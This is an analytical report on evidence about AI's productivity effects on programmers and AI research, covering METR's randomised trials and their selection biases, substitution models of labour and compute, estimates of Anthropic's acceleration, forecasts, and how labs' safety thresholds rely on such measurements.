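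Reviews of many studies find a similar pattern in software work. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) reports that studies of perceived productivity are more positive than studies with objective measures. It adds that some questionnaires hide losses. Anthropic's March 2026 poll could have done this, because it offered no answer below 1x. *Vibe Coding* (2026) finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest self-reported gains and the lowest measured effects. The gap is roughly the same between the 50% gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 and the 19% slowdown that METR measured. But those two figures come from different people using different tools, and one is for output while the other is for time, so the difference between them does not measure exaggeration.

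People can also underestimate how much AI helps them, at least on a short, self-contained task. In the Copilot trial, which was a laboratory exercise, participants estimated an average gain of about 35%, well below the measured 56%.

Subtracting 40 points from the gains reported in a current survey would therefore be a mistake. It isn't even clear how to apply that correction to a large gain. Someone who reports working three times faster believes that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI takes her 33. If she is wrong by 39 points, it takes 72 minutes and her real speed-up is 1.4x. If she is wrong by the same proportion as METR's programmers, it takes about 50 minutes and her real speed-up is 2x. The trial gives no reason to prefer either calculation, because it only included people whose true gain was near zero or below.

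People are also less likely to be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down when the effect is large. A programmer can easily think a two-hour task took less time than it did, but she would probably notice if a job that used to take a week took a morning. She could still be badly wrong about how much more she gets done in a month. The trial is therefore only weak grounds for doubting staff at an AI company who say that agents save them time, but it is a good reason not to rely on the speedup multiple they report.

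## Why controlled trials have become harder to run

A trial with current tools would be the natural way to check people's reports of their own speed. METR began one in August 2025, but by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust the results and is changing its method. The problem matters beyond METR because studies of this kind increasingly inform decisions about deploying and governing AI (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

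### The late-2025 trial

Ten of the original 16 programmers took part again. METR also recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR again randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

When AI was allowed, tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

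For the returning programmers, though, the interval barely overlaps with that from early 2025, when AI slowed the original group by 19%. AI probably helped them more than before, unless the lower pay changed what they chose to work on. The small gain among the new programmers is more surprising, because one would expect AI to help more in small, new projects than in huge, old ones. It may be due to chance, since the two groups' intervals overlap almost completely.

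METR bases its view that programmers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 on conversations with participants. It calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. A confidence interval covers only chance variation among the tasks METR observed, so it doesn't account for tasks that never entered the trial. METR has good reason to think that AI would have helped most with those tasks.

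### Missing people and missing tasks

Programmers who joined the trial had to do about half of their tasks without AI. A growing share told METR that they would not want to work without it, even for $50 an hour and on tasks of their own choosing. One compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. The programmers who did not join were probably those who expected the most from AI.

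Between 30% and 50% of the programmers who did take part told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. If such an issue was randomly assigned to be done without AI, the extra 18 hours would earn $900 at the new rate, compared with $2,700 at the old one. METR says the pay cut probably contributed, but thinks the main reason was that people now expected more from AI.

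Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI. With AI, five of them take nine hours and the other five take two. The more of the two-hour tasks she withholds, the smaller the saving that a trial will find:

| Tasks she submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 55 | 45% |
| Eight, withholding two that AI would do in two hours | 80 | 51 | 36% |
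| Six, withholding four | 60 | 47 | 22% |
| Five, withholding all of them | 50 | 45 | 10% |

For example, AI might save a programmer 45% of her time, but a trial would measure a saving of only 22% if she withheld four of her tasks. Random assignment would still give a fair estimate for the tasks she submitted. Recruiting more programmers who behave like her would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate of the overall saving would still be too low.

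METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of programmers who withheld any tasks, and it doesn't measure how many they withheld. METR thinks the bias is limited because the missing people and tasks are a minority. If half of the programmers withheld four tasks each and the rest withheld none, the trial in this example would find a saving of 36%. But METR expects the problem to grow as models improve, because people will have more to lose from being randomly assigned to work without AI.

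Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This can hide a gain too, if people give up on the hard tasks. Suppose eight of the no-AI tasks take 5 hours each and two take 20, for an average of 8. If people abandon the two long tasks, the average falls to 5. If similar tasks take an average of 4 hours with AI, the saving looks like 20% when it is really 50%. METR's first trial adjusted for how long people had expected each task to take, which would correct for abandoned tasks that looked long from the start, but not for those that were unexpectedly hard.

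Agents made it difficult even to record how long a task took, because programmers often worked on something else while they waited. If an agent runs for an hour and the programmer spends 50 minutes on another job, the task might count as an hour or as ten minutes. The hour includes time she spent on other work, while the ten minutes exclude any time she lost switching between the two. If she runs three agents at once, she could record the same hour three times. AI would then seem to save no time, even if she had finished three tasks in an hour that would have taken an hour each without it.

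Some programmers also said that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. METR considers this problem and the timing problem less serious than the missing people and tasks.

### Differences between tasks and programmers

If AI saved about the same proportion of time on every task, it would hardly matter which tasks people withheld. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger who writes as TFD (2026) used METR's public data to see how much the savings varied.

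TFD estimated that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where the programmer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This suggests that programmers had some idea of where AI would help, which they would need to withhold the tasks with the largest gains. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, because larger cut-offs gave larger differences, and did not calculate margins of error. AI can also save an hour only on a task that takes longer than an hour without it, so the difference may partly reflect task length. The highest estimated saving for an individual programmer was 25%.

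TFD then made a rough correction for the missing data. It assumes that half of all tasks and half of all programmers are missing, and that they resemble those with the highest gains in the data. This raises the estimated saving to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large saving and does not present the result as a best guess, but the true saving could still be higher. Finishing a task in 2 hours instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, and an estimate based on submitted tasks can't show how many such tasks programmers withheld.

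### Giving everyone the same task

METR is considering a return to fixed tasks, because people can't withhold tasks that the researchers choose. The result then depends heavily on which tasks the researchers pick and how they set them up. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on ordinary programming, run with Anthropic's support. Shen and Tamkin were mainly interested in how much people learn when they work with AI.

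In one trial, 52 programmers attempted two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write a complete, correct answer to either task on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz about the library without AI.

The AI group was not significantly faster. If AI had no effect on speed, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time. The AI group also scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz.

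Screen recordings help explain why the chatbot saved so little time. Some people asked it as many as 15 questions or spent up to 11 minutes writing them, and only 16 of the 25 people with a usable recording asked it for code at all. The four who had it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes on average, but they scored 39% on the quiz. The experiment might well have shown a clear gain in speed if people had been told to let the AI do all the work, so it is poor evidence about how much time current agents save. But it also measured what people learned, which METR's trials did not. That matters if they later have to check an agent's work.

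In an early pilot study by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could record people's screens. Cheating like this makes AI look less useful than it is. If AI cuts a task from 100 minutes to 50, and 35% of the comparison group secretly use it, that group's average falls to 82.5 minutes. The measured saving is then 39% instead of 50%.

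In the last pilot, which had 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. People without AI struggled with basic Python syntax, and only 60% finished in time, compared with 90% of the AI group. Shen and Tamkin wanted to study how people learn Trio, so they added syntax hints for the main experiment, and the difference in speed was no longer significant. The pilot was small, so its result could be a fluke, but a few hints may have been enough to change whether AI appeared to save time. The time limit also hid some of AI's advantage in the main experiment, because four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task, while everyone with AI did.

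### Other ways to form a comparison group

METR could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person works either with AI or without it for the whole study. Nobody would then have a reason to hold back particular tasks. But heavy AI users would have to accept a 50% chance of working without it the entire time, so more of them would refuse to join.

Randomising people also makes the result less precise, because programmers differ in speed and the trial no longer compares each person with themselves. Suppose a typical programmer is either 1.65 times as fast as the average or 1.65 times as slow. With 57 people split into two groups, chance alone could produce anything from a 23% time saving to a 30% slowdown, so the trial could not distinguish an 18% saving from chance. It could easily detect a threefold speed-up, which is a 67% saving. The loss of precision therefore matters less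 if AI's effect is large.

A short, intensive experiment with high pay might persuade more people to give up AI, since they would lose it for days instead of months. But it can't include long projects, and its funders have to pay for all the work done without AI. In its survey report, METR (2026) notes that trials might become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. At $150 an hour, a hundred no-AI tasks of 40 hours each would cost $600,000 in pay alone, even if people with AI could finish each one in an afternoon.

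A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests a cheaper method, in which researchers time people who have the latest AI and only estimate how long the work would take without it. Its example is a basic interpreter for the programming language JavaScript, which it estimates would take a person 80 hours without AI. Like the estimates from transcripts, this method relies on a guess where a randomised trial would use a measurement. The post acknowledges that both people and AI systems are bad at such estimates. If the interpreter would take 40 hours instead of 80, the true uplift would be half of what the experiment reports.

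Comparing a newer model with an older one avoids the problem, because nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own active time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

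That figure is the gain from replacing one model with another, so it doesn't show how much AI helps in total. Compared with working without AI, the total speedup from Fable 5 would be 1.8x if Opus 4.6 had made no difference on this task, and 3.6x if Opus 4.6 had already made people twice as fast. The task also has an automatic score, which suits AI, and the eight hours count only the time people were active, so an agent could keep working while its user did something else. METR published the pilot as an unpolished note that had gone through less review than its research posts.

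A lab could apply the same idea to real work by choosing at random which staff get a new model a few weeks early. Few people would refuse, since everyone would keep the AI they already had. But colleagues share code and results, so those still waiting would benefit from the others' work with the new model, which would shrink the measured difference. A few weeks may also be too short for people to learn to use the model well or for their research to produce results.

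Researchers can sometimes study AI's effects without randomization because companies adopt AI at different times. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) did this for ordinary software work at 718 firms, using records of 300 million events such as code changes and meetings. They compared how work changed at firms that had adopted AI with how it changed over the same period at firms that had not. Coding productivity rose, but not all of the gain reached the firms' software output. When firms used agents, code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

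Firms decide when to adopt AI, so the early adopters may have been improving faster for other reasons. Still, the result suggests that AI can create extra work for the colleagues who review code. METR's trials would miss this work because they timed the programmers who wrote the code.

### Trials of AI research itself

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab has published a randomised trial comparing its researchers' work with and without AI. The 2024 trial at Google, which builds frontier models, had 96 engineers do an ordinary software task. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic in autumn 2026, using evidence that included internal performance data, records of computing power and staffing, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Lorica mentions no trial in his account of it. Outside the labs, the closest public examples are METR's pilot and the small trial in which five people reproduced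 published results.

Chan and colleagues propose trials that compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on AI research tasks, with fixed rules for how people and AI interact. If AI alone did as well as people with AI, that would suggest people no longer added much to those tasks. Chan and colleagues rate such trials as moderately feasible. Experts are expensive to recruit, and trials are hard to compare because participants differ in skill. Companies may also dislike the results, because if people with AI did much better than AI alone, that could undermine the marketing of AI agents, while the opposite result could worry the public about unemployment or loss of control.

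Social scientists have run a large trial with a similar design. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published findings. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human involvement. The assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams, but no better than the teams without AI. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the time saved in the five-person trial, which measured speed but not accuracy and used a coding agent instead of a chatbot.

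A convincing trial inside a lab would need real research tasks, including decisions about what to try and what the results mean. To stop researchers from withholding tasks, their managers could list them before the random draw. Both groups would also need the same computing power for their experiments. Otherwise, researchers with agents might prepare and run many more experiments, and part of the apparent gain from AI would come from the extra chips. The lab would have to decide whether the chips that run the agents count towards the limit.

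The people who grade the results should not know who used AI. This is difficult if they can recognise AI-written code or prose, but if a project produces a new training method, they can test it on data that neither group has seen. The trial also has to last long enough, because a short time limit could favour AI, as it did on RE-Bench. A gain measured over an afternoon might not hold over a month.

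If researchers are out of practice at working without AI, a trial that suddenly takes it away could overstate what the lab gained by adopting it. Giving the comparison group an older model would reduce this problem, but the trial would then measure only the gain from the newer model over the older one.

A large lab would lose only a small share of its output to a trial. Suppose ten researchers work without AI for four weeks, and that AI normally makes them four times as productive. The lab loses three-quarters of their usual output, or 30 researcher-weeks. In a lab with 500 researchers, that is about 0.1% of a year's work. But if researchers differ in speed as much as the programmers in the earlier example, comparing these ten with ten colleagues who have AI could detect a fourfold gain but might not distinguish a 1.5x gain from none.

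## From faster tasks to faster AI progress

If AI made every researcher in a lab four times as productive, the lab's models would probably improve less than four times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, time for the tests to run and colleagues to check the results. Suppose a project takes ten working days: four for writing code and setting up an experiment, five for training a model and one for a colleague's review. If AI makes the coding and setup four times faster, the project takes seven days, a speed-up of about 1.4x. The researcher can start other projects while she waits, but those projects need chips and reviewers too.

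The extra projects may also be worth less. A researcher with sixteen ideas and time for four will test the four that look most promising. If AI lets her test all sixteen, the twelve she adds will be the ones she thought less promising.

Agents run on chips too, so a lab that runs more of them may have less computing power left to test what they propose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats chips for experiments, for running AI models and for training them as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data.

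### Four times the labour, the same chips

METR's square-root rule for combining coding with other work can also combine labour with compute (computing power). If the two count equally, it is:

research output = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

Labour and compute both start at 1, so a value of 4 means four times the starting amount. In this version, called Cobb-Douglas, the two inputs substitute for each other moderately well. If AI raises effective labour fourfold and compute stays fixed, output doubles, because the square root of 4 is 2.

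A more general formula covers cases where they substitute better or worse than that:

research output = (0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. If σ is 0.5, labour and compute are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

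research output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ labour + 0.5 ÷ compute)

With four times the labour, output is 1 ÷ (0.125 + 0.5), or 1.6x. More labour shrinks the first term in the brackets, but the second stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed 2x.

| Labour rises by | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Good substitutes (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2x | 2.3x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
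| 100x | 1.98x | 10x | 30x |

The choice of σ matters little when labour doubles but enormously when it rises a hundredfold. People who agree on how much AI helps research today can therefore disagree widely about how much far better AI would help.

### How well labour can replace chips

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives arguments for and against a compute bottleneck. The argument against is that with more labour, a lab can design its experiments more carefully, try ideas on small models first and run only the most promising ones. The argument for is that the lab eventually has to test ideas at full size, and more thinking can't replace those tests.

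One study tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek (a Chinese lab) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. For every 1% fall in its relative price, the labs used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This implies a σ of about 2.6, which makes labour and compute good substitutes.

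Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which labs need experiments close in size to their best models, so each experiment becomes more expensive as the models grow. In this version they estimated σ at about zero, which means extra labour would achieve nothing unless labs also ran more large experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence, because both come from the same 27 data points, one for each lab in each year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

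Whether faster tasks lead to faster AI progress probably depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence as mixed. In Anthropic's automated research projects, the April method made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4, while the August methods kept their gains on larger models.

The formulas also treat a fourfold gain as if the same people worked four times faster. Four times as many people, or many agents working in parallel, would achieve less because they would duplicate some of each other's work. In practice, compute doesn't stay fixed either. When OpenAI's experiments per person reached a record in August 2026, its computing power had been growing too.

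### What software companies lose along the way

No published figures track AI's effect through each stage of AI research, but some do for ordinary software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. Tools that suggest the next lines of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

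Much of this gain disappeared before the software reached users. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI had only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to steps that still depend on people, and they estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. With equal weights in the formula above, that elasticity would limit the total gain to 1.26x, no matter how much work AI did.

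Some of the apparent loss may come from how the work was counted, since developers can split their work into smaller commits or put more changes into each release. But data from four app marketplaces also show a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use. The lack of growth in use is probably specific to apps, which compete for people's limited time. A better training method doesn't need an audience, but someone still has to combine it with other changes, test the result and decide whether to use it, much as with a software release.

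*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise.

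Only part of the doubling seems to be due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate of the gain was 1.46x. Two other methods gave about 1.14x and 1.18x, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these two estimates understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

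The extra code left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests, because the company's total tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Review had slowed firms down in Chen and Stratton's data, but this company avoided much of that delay by having people review less.

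The steady revert rate is reassuring but shows little about the value of the extra code. People revert a change when they notice it has broken something, and He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes. The same rate would be less reassuring in a research lab, where a mistake in an experiment often produces a believable wrong number instead of a crash. A lab that cut back on review in this way might not notice such mistakes for some time.

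AI spending also grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

### Measuring progress directly

Another approach is to skip the individual steps and measure how fast the models improve. The usual measure of algorithmic progress is how much less compute it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, if chip prices stayed the same, a model that cost $36 million to train would cost $6 million a year later and $1 million the year after that. If progress were twice as fast, the cost would fall to $1 million in the first year, a 36-fold gain.

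Models also improve because labs train them with more compute. Suppose that each year labs use four times as much compute and better algorithms make training six times as efficient. Together, these have the same effect as a 24-fold increase in compute. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly efficiency gain becomes 36-fold and the combined increase becomes 144-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which researchers usually use for this kind of growth, that is 1.56 times the old pace. So if labour quadruples and the Cobb-Douglas formula holds, algorithms improve twice as fast, but models improve only about 1.6 times as fast.

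Training compute may contribute less than that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, and Kaplan says public estimates have typically been too high. If training compute grows slowly, faster algorithmic progress speeds up model progress by nearly as much.

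Kaplan also considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible, because a lab can use most of its chips to search for better algorithms and relatively few to train the model it releases. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute. If they are right, part of the sixfold gain came from having more chips for experiments, and researchers could not have achieved that part by working faster with the chips they already had.

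METR based its assessment of Anthropic on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score to measure overall progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

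The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from other labs lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also mostly covers tasks with clear answers, where agents do best. A point on the index may be harder to gain at some levels than at others, as Fithian found for time horizons, so a steeper line doesn't necessarily mean research has sped up.

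### Other causes of a faster trend

Even a real acceleration could have causes other than AI assistance. A lab may have hired more people, bought more chips for experiments or found a better way to train models. Epoch AI saw capabilities accelerate around the time labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Within a few months, models used more compute for each answer and labs relied more on reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the trend alone how much each change contributed.

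One of Epoch's four measures, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives models machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that labs had not focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, some of the acceleration on the other measures may reflect where labs directed their training more than how fast research was progressing.

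A combined trend can also speed up even when none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2x in 2024 to an annualised 8x in 2026. A capability trend that tracks the best model at any given time could accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

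To show that AI caused an acceleration, researchers have to check how other inputs changed over the same period. METR checked training compute and is confident that faster compute growth does not explain the acceleration. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

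### The AI Futures Project's estimate

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived this from METR's two figures, the roughly doubled pace and the 80% share. If models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives a factor of 1.72.

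In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Other forecasters had also been cautious. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will replace human researchers, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave a date of July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its work AI leads gave late 2027, and extrapolating staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulated futures from their full model that matched a 1.7x speed-up, the median was February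 2027. They all now think AI will probably reach this point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

These forecasts agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they all rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic. The February date also comes from keeping only the futures that match an outcome that seems to have happened, though the model gave it less than a 4% chance. This assumes that something unlikely occurred, when the measurement or the model could be wrong instead. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would change their main conclusions.

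Staff opinion had played a larger part in the group's previous forecast, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The coding uplift that Anthropic's staff reported had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, and the AI Futures Project estimated how often the gain above 1x doubled. That gain grew from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months. If the true starting uplift had been 1.5x, the doubling time would be 2.7 months, so a small error in an early survey has a large effect. The group thought staff probably overestimated their gains, and Daniel Kokotajlo used a more cautious doubling time of five months.

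The 80% figure is the weakest step in the November estimate. METR calls it a guess, and the public can't see the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026) offers an indirect check in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Cotra estimates how much more productive research labour would have to become to double the overall pace of AI progress. Because training compute accounts for some of the progress, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Under a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that labour may now have to be about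 ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12x from the company's internal models.

That match is weaker support than it looks, because staff estimates have usually been too high. Cotra's tenfold figure also refers to a gain in Redwood Research's strict sense, meaning that researchers do everything ten times faster. Someone who doubts a gain that large can use the same calculation to argue that AI caused less of the acceleration. If researchers are instead twice as productive, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast. In the earlier example with fourfold growth in training compute, models then improve only 1.2 times as fast.

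Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that chips for experiments account for much of the rest. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but experiments need compute too, and a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses the formula from Ryan Greenblatt that Kwa also relied on:

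software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Once the growth in research compute is counted, Tadepalli finds, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A simple case shows how this can happen. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour provides 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The next table shows how much the result depends on this share and on METR's measured pace:

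| Anthropic's pace compared with before | Speed-up due to AI if its share is 80% | If its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 1.4x (trend for all labs) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 1.9x (METR's main slope) | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 1.9x |

Anthropic's research compute was presumably already growing before October 2025, so only growth beyond that earlier trend can help explain an acceleration. Monthly records of how many chips its researchers used would help show whether there was any. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then part of the gain that Tadepalli attributes to compute could also be counted as an indirect effect of AI.

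### Why experts disagree about the same data

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would unfold:

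- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Research becomes so fast that bottlenecks don't hold it back for long, and people play less and less part in it.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over more of the research, but further improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, and the ones it can't do limit the overall pace. (The name comes from a rule about speeding up computer programs.)
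- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over some tasks, further progress turns out to need new kinds of work that only people can do.

Early on, all four could produce rising benchmark scores, heavy use of agents and a moderate acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which seems to favour an explosion. But Toner and colleagues point out that when nobody has seen a bottleneck, it is hard to tell whether none exists or one has yet to take effect.

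Each side can also explain away evidence against it. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard in 2025, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software around the models and thought better tools would soon fix the problem. When AI automates more tasks, the optimists expect the gains to speed up work on the rest. The sceptics reply that AI first took the tasks that are easy to describe and check, so the rest may be different in kind.

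Historical data are weak evidence about whether automating AI research would lead to an explosion or a fizzle. The important quantity is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If it is above 1, the gains from more AI labour outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. But the data are limited, and these estimates favour an explosion only if a shortage of chips doesn't hold back progress.

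Toner and colleagues suggest evidence that would distinguish between the other possibilities. If researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old, that supports the expanding pie. A lab could also report how much of its compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people, which would show how far its leaders trust AI to choose the questions. When their report came out in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for proposing experiments or setting research strategy. They warn that there may be little data on AI's progress at these harder tasks until shortly before AI can do all of AI research.

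## How labs and reviewers use the evidence in safety decisions

Some AI companies' safety rules depend on how far AI has automated their research. If AI could do this research alone, or make it much faster, models could gain dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them. The companies have therefore set thresholds for this automation and said which safeguards they plan to have in place when a model reaches them. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, they use the same kinds of tests, surveys and records that have produced such different estimates of the speed of research.

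### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
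- AI progress has become twice as fast, or Anthropic expects it to, probably because of automated research.

To count as doubled, the pace must be twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

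"Twice as fast" refers to how quickly models improve, not to how productive researchers are. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective. Together, these have the same effect as nine times the compute. At twice the pace, one year brings two years of progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase in compute. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

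Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights and a fixed number of chips for experiments, researchers would have to be nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Even if the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 were accurate, models would improve only 1.5 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

OpenAI's threshold is closer to a measure of uplift. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would.

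| Threshold | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI could replace all its researchers | Tests of entire research jobs, including their cost | Most benchmarks test separate tasks and little judgment |
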